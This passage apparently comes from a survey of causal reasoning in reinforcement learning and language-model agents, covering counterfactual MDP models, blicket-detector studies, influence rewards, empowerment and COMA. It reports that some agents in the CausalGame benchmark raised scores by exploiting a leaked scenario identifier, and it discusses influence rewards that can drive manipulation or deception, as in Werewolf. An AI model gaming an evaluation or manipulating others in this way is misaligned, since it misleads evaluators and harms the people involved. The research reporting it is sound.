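Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much counterfactual probabilities can depend on choosing the Gumbel-max model. They calculated the lowest and highest probabilities across all causal models that fit the data and satisfy two conditions. The first is stability, and the second is that an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely in the replay. The Gumbel-max model sometimes violates the second condition. In a small example, it raised the probability of such an outcome from 0.60 to 0.65, while any value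 from 0 to 1 was consistent with the data alone.

They then looked for the policy with the highest worst-case return and compared it with the policy chosen using the Gumbel-max model. The table gives the average worst-case return over 100 recorded episodes in each environment.

| Environment | Policy from the full range of models | Policy from the Gumbel-max model |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fairly predictable | 346 | 304 |
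| Grid world, very unpredictable | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The first policy was chosen for its worst case, so it was bound to do at least as well here, and the size of the gaps is more informative. The choice of causal model matters less when chance plays a small part. The average distance between the lowest and highest probabilities was 0.08 in the predictable grid world and 0.55 in the unpredictable one. The Gumbel-max model also estimated average returns accurately, and in one of the sepsis cases its policy did better on average.

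A wrong assumption can also distort judgments about which actions were to blame. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) looked for the fewest actions an agent would have had to change to get a better result. They also accounted for uncertainty in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. In one grid-world episode, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action was enough to avoid the fire in most replays, but the agent had to change two to have a good chance of reaching the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary.

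The right assumption depends on the type of outcome. The Gumbel-max model treats outcomes as unordered, which suits a choice between loan products but not a credit rating that runs from poor to excellent. For ordered outcomes, Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, use a single hidden score with the same noise in both versions of events, so a change that raises the score can never lower the rating. They tested several assumptions on simulated systems where they knew the true counterfactuals. Using the wrong assumption made the counterfactual error three to nine times larger, even when the model fitted the data equally well, and more data didn't reduce the error.

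### Adding the average effect to what happened

A robot or a boat moves through continuous space, so its possible outcomes don't form a short list. One simple approach is to start with the observed outcome and add the average difference between the two actions:

outcome under a′ ≈ observed outcome + (average under a′ − average under a)

A forward model can supply both averages. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves that the mean squared error of this estimate equals the variance of the individual effect, which is the effect of switching actions in a single case. If switching always has the same effect, the estimate is exact.

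In the grid world, the estimate works for the spider but fails for the box. Suppose the agent and the spider both go left, and we want to know what would have happened if the agent had stayed still. The spider's average movement is zero under both actions, so the estimate correctly leaves its actual move unchanged, whereas a forward model alone would predict no movement. The box moves 0.9 squares left on average when the agent pushes it. If it sticks, its observed movement is zero, and adding the average difference implies that without the push it would have moved 0.9 squares right, towards the agent.

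*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows that the approach works well in many physical systems. In its main example, an engine and a current push a boat as separate forces, so over a short time the current adds about the same movement whatever the engine does. The paper proves a bound on the error, relative to the variance of the disturbance, that shrinks with the square of the time step. In four simulators with image observations, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactuals without the correction and 86–96% with it. The correction required no retraining or counterfactual data. In a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the corrected predictions explained 90–94%, but with sixteen times more ordinary data.

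The same paper identifies cases where the correction fails, including disturbances that scale the effect of a command and sudden changes such as collisions. The sticking box is an extreme case of scaling, because sticking reduces the effect of the push to zero. *Look Back* (2026) trains policies with learned counterfactual models. Its method learns the counterfactual transition itself, whereas Buesing and colleagues gave their algorithm the rules of the environment and had it infer only the scenario.

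### Sharing the inferred physics

Yang and colleagues designed WhatIf for robots that push and grasp objects, where effects vary a lot from case to case. Suppose a robot arm pushes a red block, which hits a blue one. The model infers the blocks' mass and friction, and the random disturbances in that attempt, from how the blocks moved. It then uses these same values to predict the result of every other action. For each action, it builds a new graph of which objects affect which. If the arm grasps the red block instead, the link from the red block to the blue one may disappear, and the model then predicts no collision between them. If nothing acts on an object under either action, its predicted outcome is exactly the one observed.

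Comparing two plans under the same inferred conditions also takes fewer simulated attempts, because much of the luck cancels out when we subtract one return from the other. If the two returns are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.9, the planner needs only a tenth as many attempts for the same accuracy as it would with independently drawn conditions. It can also reject a new plan that would too often do worse than the old one under the same conditions, and distinguish failures that a better action would have avoided from those that no action could have prevented.

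Replaying an episode with different actions depends on inferring the right physics, and Yang and colleagues prove that ordinary data can't guarantee that. Their proof compares two worlds in which U is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. In the first world, both actions produce the outcome U. In the second, the first action produces U and the second produces −U. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds, but switching actions while U stays fixed reverses the outcome's sign only in the second world. If U has variance 1, predicting the other action's outcome in that world by adding the average effect to the observed outcome gives a mean squared error of 4, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

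WhatIf's training includes a check called the round-trip loss. The model predicts the outcome of an action the robot didn't take, infers the physics again from that imagined outcome, and then predicts the result of the original action. The loss is the difference between this last prediction and the actual outcome. It penalises a model whose inferred physics depends on which action it considers. But it can't show which world is the true one, because both worlds in the proof pass the check perfectly. In the second world, the imagined outcome is −U, from which the model recovers U and then the original outcome. Choosing between the two worlds requires assumptions built into the model, or a simulator that can repeat a moment with the same noise and a different action.

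Yang and colleagues report no experimental results. They describe the robot simulations, competing methods and measurements they would use, and they would compare WhatIf's inferred effects with the simple average effect. Until someone runs these tests, there is no evidence that the shared physics improves a robot's predictions or decisions.

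## Can an agent learn causal reasoning by trial and error?

Counterfactually-guided policy search and WhatIf have the steps of causal inference built in. A designer can also leave these steps out, reward an agent for solving problems that require causal reasoning, and see whether it finds its own method. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* with a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next.

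### A new causal graph in every episode

Each episode used a new causal graph with five variables. The simulator drew the strength of each possible link at random from −1, 0 and +1. To compute a variable, it multiplied each cause by the strength of its link, summed the results and added a little noise. One variable without causes always stayed hidden, so it could act as a confounder.

The agent spent the first four steps gathering information. In the interventional condition, it chose a visible variable at each step, the simulator forced that variable to 5, and the agent saw the values of the other visible variables. In the quiz that followed, the simulator forced a visible variable to −5 and showed the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the forced variable earns about 0. To earn more,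 the agent has to know what the forced variable affects.

Training adjusted the network's weights over many episodes. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the agent on 408 new graphs, none of which was a training graph with its variables renumbered. With the weights frozen, the agent could store what it learned about a test graph only in its short-term memory. This is meta-learning, in which slow learning across many tasks produces a network that can learn a new task quickly.

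Dasgupta and colleagues varied what the agent saw before the quiz:

| Condition | Information before the quiz | When it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Ordinary samples, without interference | Less useful than the conditions below |
| Conditional | Samples in which the chosen variable happens to equal 5 | Beat the best use of correlations if the forced variable had a visible or hidden cause |
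| Interventional | Samples in which the simulator forces the chosen variable to 5 | Beat the conditional agent if a hidden confounder affected the forced variable |
| Counterfactual | As interventional, but the quiz repeats the noise of the last step | Beat the interventional agent if several variables tied for the highest average |

The "best use of correlations" is the associative baseline, which uses the exact value of every correlation but treats the forced value as an ordinary observation. Suppose A affects B with strength −1, and the simulator forces B to −5. In ordinary data, such a low B would suggest that A is high, about 2.5 on average, so the baseline predicts a reward of 2.5 for choosing A. But forcing B doesn't change A, so the actual reward is about 0. The conditional agent received significantly more reward than this baseline (p = 0.00006), although it had seen no interventions.

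Across all graphs, the interventional agent was only slightly better than the conditional one (p = 0.06), but the gap was clear in the confounded cases (p = 0.00001). In every condition where agents could choose variables, they did better than agents that chose at random, so they had also learned which experiments were informative. The conditions ranked in the same order on graphs with six variables.

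The simulator prevented loops in these graphs by drawing links only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, which also made the task easier. An agent that learned this convention in training would already know the direction of every possible link and would only have to find its strength. The conditional agent's success is therefore weak evidence that a network can discover causal direction from correlations.

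The counterfactual agent also had help from the simulator, which repeated the noise and rewarded the agent according to what would have happened. No agent receives such a reward outside a simulator.

### Which switch controls which light?

The agent in these experiments stored what it learned about a graph in a memory that nobody could read directly. *Causal Induction from Visual Observations for Goal Directed Tasks* (Nair, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used a network that produces the graph explicitly. Its agent enters a simulated house with five or seven switches and the same number of lights, and has to find out which switches control which lights before it can match the lighting in a goal image. It sees the house only as a 32-by-32-pixel image from above. Light from different lamps overlaps, so the kitchen may look brighter because of a lamp in the living room.

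The method has three steps:

1. A fixed routine presses each switch once. If the house has a master switch that must be on for the others to work, the routine looks for that one first.
2. For each press, a network compares the images before and after, combines the difference with the action, and updates its estimate of the graph. An attention mechanism, which gives some parts of the graph more weight than others, limits each update to the relevant links.
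3. A policy receives the present image, the goal image and the finished graph, and presses switches to reach the goal. It has no memory, so it can learn the wiring only from the graph.

The policy also uses attention to select one effect at a time from the graph. With five switches and 50 training wirings, it had these success rates on new wirings.

| Wiring | Policy without attention | Policy with attention |
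|---|---|---|
| One switch for each light | 84% | 100% |
| One switch may control several lights | 51% | 95% |
| Several switches may control one light | 59% | 94% |
| Master switch | 90% | 98% |

Both policies used graphs from the same network, so the gap between them comes from how they use the graphs. With five switches, the full method almost matched a policy given the true wiring. It also generalised better than a memory-based agent modelled on Dasgupta and colleagues' agent, though a version of the memory-based agent given the true state of the lights instead of images did better in a few cases with seven switches.

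This is strong evidence that an explicit graph helps an agent handle new wirings, but the agent learned very little by trial and error. The researchers trained the graph network on the correct graphs and trained the policy to imitate a planner that knew the wiring. They also fixed the routine for pressing switches in advance.

Nothing in the house changed by itself, so the total effect of each press was also its controlled effect. If a lamp flickered at random, comparing the two images would not be enough to tell its flicker from the effect of the switch.

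### Small policies that compete for control

Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, also wanted agents to cope with new tasks, but they divided up the policy instead of learning a graph. Their agent consists of several small policies, called primitives, with no central controller. Each primitive compresses the state s into a code z and chooses an action from the code. Primitive k has an information cost

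Lₖ = KL(p(zₖ | s) ‖ N(0, 1))

where KL measures how far the distribution of its code in state s is from a standard bell curve. A primitive that ignores the state can keep its code on the bell curve and pay nothing. The costs also determine each primitive's share of control:

αₖ = exp(Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

If two primitives use 2 and 1 units of information, their shares are 73% and 27%. They split the reward in the same proportions, and each receives a penalty that grows with the amount of information it uses. A primitive therefore benefits from using a lot of information only in states where it can turn that information into reward, which encourages the primitives to specialise. A further penalty discourages any one primitive from taking over in every state.

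In one test, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk in the open had to reach a randomly chosen goal in a maze. With three possible goals, it succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 32% for the best alternative method. With ten goals, the figures were 40% and 11%. A version of the method with a central controller succeeded in 21% of attempts with three goals and 11% with ten, which suggests that the competition itself helped.

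This work is only loosely causal, though Corcoll and Vicente cite it as a causal approach. Goyal and colleagues hypothesize that the world is made up of a few basic mechanisms, and cite research on independent causal mechanisms in support. But their method has no causal graph, no interventions on the environment's variables, and no comparison with what another action would have done. The information cost measures how much a primitive's code depends on the state. A primitive might encode the spider's position in the grid world because it helps predict reward, even though no action affects the spider.

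### Language models and the blicket machine

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about causes, and they can reason fairly well about a causal structure when the question describes it. Finding the structure by experiment is a separate skill. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on problems in which two causes share an effect. GPT-4o and Claude showed "explaining away": they rated one cause less likely when told that the other was present.

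Psychologists have studied this skill since 2000 with the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The learner has to work out which objects are blickets. One blicket is enough to turn the machine on under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all the blickets to be on it together. Adults who only watch someone else's tests tend to assume an OR rule, but young children are more open to AND.

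Artificial agents did poorly in earlier tests. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning agents that learned the causal structures they met in training but failed on new ones. It also reviews a 2025 study in which language-model agents reliably found OR rules but failed on AND rules, much like adults.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let people and six language models choose their own tests. Each participant had four objects and could try any combination before naming the blickets and the rule. The table shows how often they got both right.

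| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

The AND rule is harder partly because it takes more evidence to establish. Trying the objects one at a time identifies every blicket under an OR rule. With two blickets and an AND rule, all four of these tests leave the machine off, which rules out an OR rule but doesn't show which combination works. Even so, GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 attempts, so not all language models fail on AND rules.

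The study also examined whether people benefit from choosing the tests or from seeing the results. One group watched another person's tests. Another group proposed their own tests but saw only the outcomes of someone else's. Planning tests did not help these learners when they could not see the results of their own tests. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the proposers.

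Language models can also practise such problems through reinforcement learning. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of training tasks with automatically checked answers, includes blicket puzzles that the model answers with "on", "off" or "undetermined". But the model reads a list of past results and doesn't choose any tests.

### Experiments with misleading evidence

The blicket machine shows the result of every trial. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language-model agents in a game where the evidence is misleading. Each agent designs a drone by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design for a fleet of 1,000.

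In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. The agent can inspect only the drones that return, and most of those have damaged antennas. The damage helped these drones survive, and the ones with working antennas are missing from the sample. Strengthening the antenna, the obvious response, therefore makes the drones less likely to survive.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, achieved a survival rate of 68%, while the best possible designs reach 78–85% depending on the scenario. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for the causal reasoning in the agent's written report, and even winning designs usually came with poor explanations. A low score might partly reflect a badly written report, but the agents also often moved away from good designs they had already found, which also suggests weak causal reasoning. Some agents raised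 their scores by using a leaked identifier to find out which hidden scenario they were in. This raised survival in the affected trials by 18.5 points on average before the researchers closed the leak.

### Repairing a system without understanding it

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, looked for the step where such reasoning fails. They simulated organisms with 20 genes in a hidden network, three external signals and three measurable traits. Each organism had one fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. A language-model agent had 31 experiments in which it could raise, lower or block genes and switch on signals. Afterwards, it had to name the fault and then propose a repair.

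Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet only 35%. A repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis because a change further down the network can cancel out a fault without removing it.

Few of the wrong diagnoses were due to a lack of evidence. The researchers could simulate every possible fault and experiment, and they found that the available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of 60 organisms. When the first symptoms fitted several faults that experiments could tell apart, the agents ran at least one experiment that counted against a rival explanation in 91% of sessions. They still named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

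They didn't choose their experiments very well, though. About 24% could distinguish the true fault from a rival, compared with 19% of randomly chosen ones. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies a related weakness, confirmation bias, using a version of the blicket task in which the model alternates between guesses and tests for 45 turns.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave seven models the complete record of a real session and varied the amount of help. When the models were also given two candidate faults and the expected result of every experiment under each, they picked the right fault in 88–100% of cases. When they were given the two faults but had to work out the expected results themselves, accuracy fell to 51–74%. The models could find and interpret the decisive result, but they lacked a reliable forward model of the organism, meaning that they often couldn't work out what it would have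 done under each fault.

The models also often failed to recognise uninformative results. When two faults would produce almost the same reading, the correct answer was "undetermined", but the models gave it only 30–53% of the time. Instead, they usually chose the fault whose predicted reading was slightly closer to the actual one.

Agents that had both raised and lowered the true cause diagnosed it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for those that had changed it in only one direction. Comparing opposite changes may make the effect easier to recognise, but agents may also have tested a gene in both directions because they already suspected it. Newer models may do better on these tests and on CausalGame, since neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

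### What a capable agent must have learned

An agent can repair an organism after a wrong diagnosis, so it can succeed at a single task without a correct causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent does need one to succeed under enough different conditions. If an agent makes the best choice after any of a large set of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its reward.

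For example, suppose it is worth carrying an umbrella only if the chance of rain is above 50%. We make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is q + (1 − q)r. We gradually raise q, and the agent starts to carry an umbrella at q = 0.375. The total chance must be 0.5 at this point, so we can infer that r is 0.2. To find out whether clouds cause rain, we can force the sky to be cloudy and see whether the switching point moves. Forcing puddles to appear would not move it, because puddles don't cause rain.

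The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent chooses optimally after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention forces or shifts a variable without regard to the values of the others.
- The best choice depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The agent's choice doesn't change any environment variable that affects its reward.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, for instance one in which a variable changes how much the reward varies but never its average.

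If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model of the environment can find good policies after such changes.

The third assumption is the most restrictive here. It holds for a weather forecaster or an image classifier, whose answers don't alter what they describe. It excludes ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, in which an agent earns reward by changing its environment, for example by pushing a box onto a target.

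A later theorem does cover agents that act on their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of up to n steps that it must complete in order. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for every such goal. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then the agent's choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

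√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the box that moves in 90% of pushes, δ = 0.1 and n = 21 give a maximum error of 0.1. With n = 201, the maximum falls to about 0.03. Longer goals require more accurate knowledge because small errors matter more over many steps.

The proof recovers this knowledge by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, the agent might choose between making the box move at least k times in 20 pushes and making it move fewer than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely option, so the value of k at which it switches options shows how often the box moves.

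An agent that needs to reach only immediate goals is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally even though an observer can't learn anything about the transition probabilities from its choices.

They also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules stay the same, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less favourable conditions.

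Both theorems show that someone with access to enough of an agent's choices could compute a model from them, but not that the agent consults a model when it acts. The model in the later theorem is less causal than the one in the earlier theorem. It gives the probability of each next state for each action, but when two variables change in the same step, it doesn't show which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

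You can't use such a model to answer every question about what an agent controls, either. The transition probabilities are the same whether the agent has no effect on the spider or its choice and a hidden coin flip together determine what the spider does, so the same policy is optimal in both cases. An agent could pursue every goal perfectly, and you still couldn't tell from its choices whether it had moved the spider.

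## How can an action's influence on other agents and on objects be measured?

A designer can build a measure of influence into an agent's training, even though the agent's choices may not reveal what it controls. The measure compares what is likely to happen after the action the agent took with what is likely on average across all the actions it could have taken. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses such a measure to reward agents for changing what other agents do.

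### A reward for influencing others

Each agent receives the reward αe + βc, where e is the ordinary reward from the environment, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights. For agent K, the influence reward adds up one term for every other agent J:

c = Σ_J KL( p(J's action | K's action, s) ‖ p(J's action | s) )

Here s is J's situation, and KL again measures how far one distribution is from another. The first distribution is how J is likely to act given what K did. The second, the baseline, averages J's behaviour over every action K might have taken, weighted by how likely K was to take it.

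Suppose K walks 20% of the time in some situation and otherwise stands still. J usually walks if K walks, and usually stands still if K stands still.

| K's action | How often | J walks | J stays | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 20% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.32 bits |
| Stand still | 80% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.12 bits |
| Average | | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.36 bits |

The reward for walking is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.26) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.74), or 1.32 bits. Walking earns more than standing still because it moves J further from its average behaviour. The average reward, 0.36 bits, is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. It would be zero if J ignored K, and also if K always walked, since J's average behaviour would then be its response to walking. K therefore earns a positive average reward only if it varies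 its actions and J responds differently to them.

Two agents may also walk towards the same apple because both can see it, which makes the apple a confounder. The formula controls for this by holding fixed what J sees and remembers, so that only K's action varies. Jaques and colleagues call the comparison counterfactual, but it is closer to an intervention in one particular situation, because it doesn't infer the noise behind J's actual choice. It measures how much K's action changed the probabilities of J's actions, but can't determine whether J would have made the same move anyway.

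### Results in two social dilemmas

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games, each with five agents that earn a point for every apple they pick. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Everyone does better if all the agents cooperate, but each can gain in the short term by not cooperating.

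The method has three versions. In the basic version, the training program reads J's action probabilities directly from J's network, and agents that earn the influence reward can influence only agents that don't. In one Cleanup run, the single influencer learned to move only when it was going to pick an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their field of view.

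In the communication version, every agent also sends a symbol at each step, and the others receive it at the next step. The influence reward trains only the choice of symbols, while the ordinary reward trains the agents' other actions. In Cleanup, this worked best when the choice of symbols earned no ordinary reward.

In the third version, each agent trains a network to predict the others' next actions, then uses that network to estimate how they would have responded if the agent had acted differently. Agents therefore don't need access to each other's networks. Inaccurate predictions make the reward noisy, so an agent is rewarded only for influencing agents it can see.

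The table shows the total reward of the whole group at the end of training.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, communication | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion, the best earlier method, penalises an agent if its reward differs too much from the rest of the group's, so the agents must be able to see one another's rewards. All three versions of the influence reward beat the standard algorithm in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. Agents that could see the others' actions but had no influence reward did worse than agents with the basic version of the reward, so extra information alone doesn't explain the gain over the standard algorithm.

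The results come from the best settings the researchers found, with five runs each. They excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer competitor raises the group's total.

### Cooperation or manipulation

The formula does not distinguish helping another agent from harming it. In a further test, one agent could eat apples or first open a box in which another agent was trapped. An agent trained with the standard algorithm never opened the box, while one trained with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. But in this game, the most influential action also happened to be the one that helped the trapped agent.

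Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. They expect influence through messages to be safer, because listeners learn only from their own reward and can ignore symbols that don't help them. In their experiments, listeners that were more responsive to messages also received more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is only weak evidence that the messages helped, because the runs used different training settings, and good settings could have improved both responsiveness and reward. The argument that messages are safer also depends on agents meeting repeatedly, so that a liar loses its influence, whereas an agent might benefit from lying in a single encounter.

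Later work has changed which kinds of influence are rewarded. *PIMAEX* (2025) multiplies an agent's influence on another agent by the other's reward, so the agent gains from influence that benefits the other agent and loses from influence that harms it. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards language models for messages that move a group's decisions in an intended direction. In the game Werewolf, where a few players are secretly wolves, a model on the wolves' side earns this reward if the good players suspect one another or avoid voting against wolves. Whether a reward for influence leads to cooperation or deception therefore depends on the agent's other rewards and on how the game works.

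### Influence on an object

The same formula works if we replace the other agent's next action with an object's next state. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, call the result causal action influence:

C(s) = averageₐ KL( p(object's next state | s, a) ‖ p(object's next state | s) )

The average is over all available actions, each equally likely, and it measures how much information the action carries about the object's next state.

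In the small grid world, going left pushes the box beside the agent, and the box moves in 90% of pushes. If the agent chooses at random among left, right and stay, the box moves 30% of the time. Going left contributes 1.15 bits and each of the other actions 0.51, so the box's score, the average over the three actions, is 0.72 bits. If the agent is one square further away, no action can move the box and the box's score is zero. The spider's score is always zero, because it goes left half the time whatever the agent does.

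The measure doesn't count the spider's random movements as the agent's influence, because it compares probabilities instead of single outcomes. For the same reason, the spider would also score zero in the hidden-coin world, even though the agent does affect it there.

Like any test of whether an object is controllable, causal action influence gives the same result whichever action the agent takes. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that it can identify situations in which the agent has influence, but not which of the agent's actions were causes.

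To compute it, they train a forward model that predicts a bell curve for the object's next position. They sample 64 random actions and compare each action's prediction with the mixture of all 64 predictions. In a simulation of a robot arm, they tested how well this measure distinguished situations in which the arm could affect an object from those in which it couldn't. It scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 for the uncertainty in the object's next position, 0.79 for a contact sensor and 0.46 for a method based on a network's attention weights.

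### Robots that seek influence

When causal action influence was its only reward, the simulated arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air. When the arm had to move the object to a target, adding the measure to the task reward let it reach a 60% success rate four times faster.

Seitzer and colleagues found two other uses for the influence measure. When the arm explored, it could pick the action whose predicted result differed most from the average, which made learning about twice as fast as with random exploration. It could also learn more often from past episodes in which it had a lot of influence. With all three techniques, the arm reached 95% success in 3,000 episodes.

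The method requires the agent to see the full state, and someone has to divide that state into objects in advance. It also depends on an accurate forward model, but Seitzer and colleagues found that networks sometimes had difficulty learning how actions affect objects.

*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) made this learning easier for a four-legged robot that pushes objects with its body. Its forward model starts with a simple rule that an object moves only if the robot is close to it and heading towards it. A network then learns corrections for friction, collisions and other effects that the rule leaves out. The robot earned a task reward only when the object reached its target, but it also received a bonus for influence and a penalty for jerky commands. In simulation, it learned with less experience than the alternatives, including in tasks with walls in the way. The learned policy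 also worked on a real robot without further training.

Zhang, Yu and Tsang (2025) apply the measure outside robotics. In *Causal-Aware Intelligent QoE Optimization for VR Interaction with Adaptive Keyframe Extraction*, they use it to decide which ways of dividing bandwidth and computing power among virtual-reality users are worth exploring.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is an older measure that gives a single number for the whole state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes their version as the capacity of a channel from a sequence of n actions to the state at the end of it:

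E(s) = max I(a₁, …, aₙ ; final state | s)

Here I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the sequence in advance. *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) proposes empowerment as a way for vehicles to reduce congestion. It stresses that the formula is about the actions an agent could take, not the one it takes. An agent that seeks empowerment moves to states from which it could bring about many different futures.

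Suppose the box in the grid world never sticks and there are no walls nearby. On open floor, the agent's three actions lead to three different states, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Beside the box, the actions also lead to three different states, so one-step empowerment is the same, but the causal action influence on the box rises from 0 to 0.92 bits. Two-step empowerment is higher beside the box, 2.58 bits instead of 2.32, because the agent can return to its starting square with the box either moved or not. But one can't tell from the number alone that the box is the reason.

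Empowerment can also be restricted to part of the state, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does with a "sensor" that selects the components the agent is meant to control. The remaining difference is that empowerment requires searching for the best way to choose actions, while causal action influence picks them at random. Over one step, causal action influence therefore cannot exceed empowerment for the same part of the state, and it is easier to compute.

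Since empowerment doesn't depend on a goal, *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses it to train a policy before the agent has a task. Other researchers have proposed assistants that maximise a person's empowerment, and so don't have to work out what the person wants. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how such an assistant affects a bystander. In their grid worlds, the assistant moves boxes that can block both the user and the bystander. They measure the harm as

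bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

where the reference assistant might, for example, act at random. They use the mutual information under each agent's actual policy instead of the maximum. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander lost empowerment in 27–96% of randomly generated worlds. The assistant's objective didn't include the bystander, so it had no reason to avoid this. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

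### Sharing out a team's reward

An action can have a lot of influence without affecting reward. A team that shares one reward has a different problem, which is to work out how much each member contributed. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method for this called COMA. During training, a central network called the critic sees the full state and all the agents' actions, and estimates the team's expected return Q. Each agent's action is then judged by

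Q(all actions) − average of Q over this agent's possible actions, with the others' actions fixed

The average is weighted by the agent's own policy. Suppose two agents can each push a heavy box or wait, and each pushes half the time. The team's expected returns are as follows.

| | Teammate pushes | Teammate waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pushes | 10 | 2 |
| Agent waits | 4 | 0 |

The ordinary baseline is 4, the average of all four outcomes. With it, an agent that pushes scores 10 − 4 = 6 if its teammate also pushes and 2 − 4 = −2 if its teammate waits. The second score discourages pushing, although only the teammate was at fault. COMA uses a baseline of 7 if the teammate pushes and 1 if it waits, so pushing scores 10 − 7 = 3 or 2 − 1 = 1. Both methods give pushing an average score of 2, but COMA's scores vary less. COMA's baseline doesn't bias learning because it doesn't depend on which action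 the agent took. With only one agent, COMA's score is the ordinary advantage.

COMA builds on difference rewards, a method that compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action. That method requires choosing the default and usually needs extra simulations. COMA's critic instead estimates the value of each of an agent's possible actions in a single pass.

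Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. The table shows the percentage of battles won.

| Units on each side | Best independent learners | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
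| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

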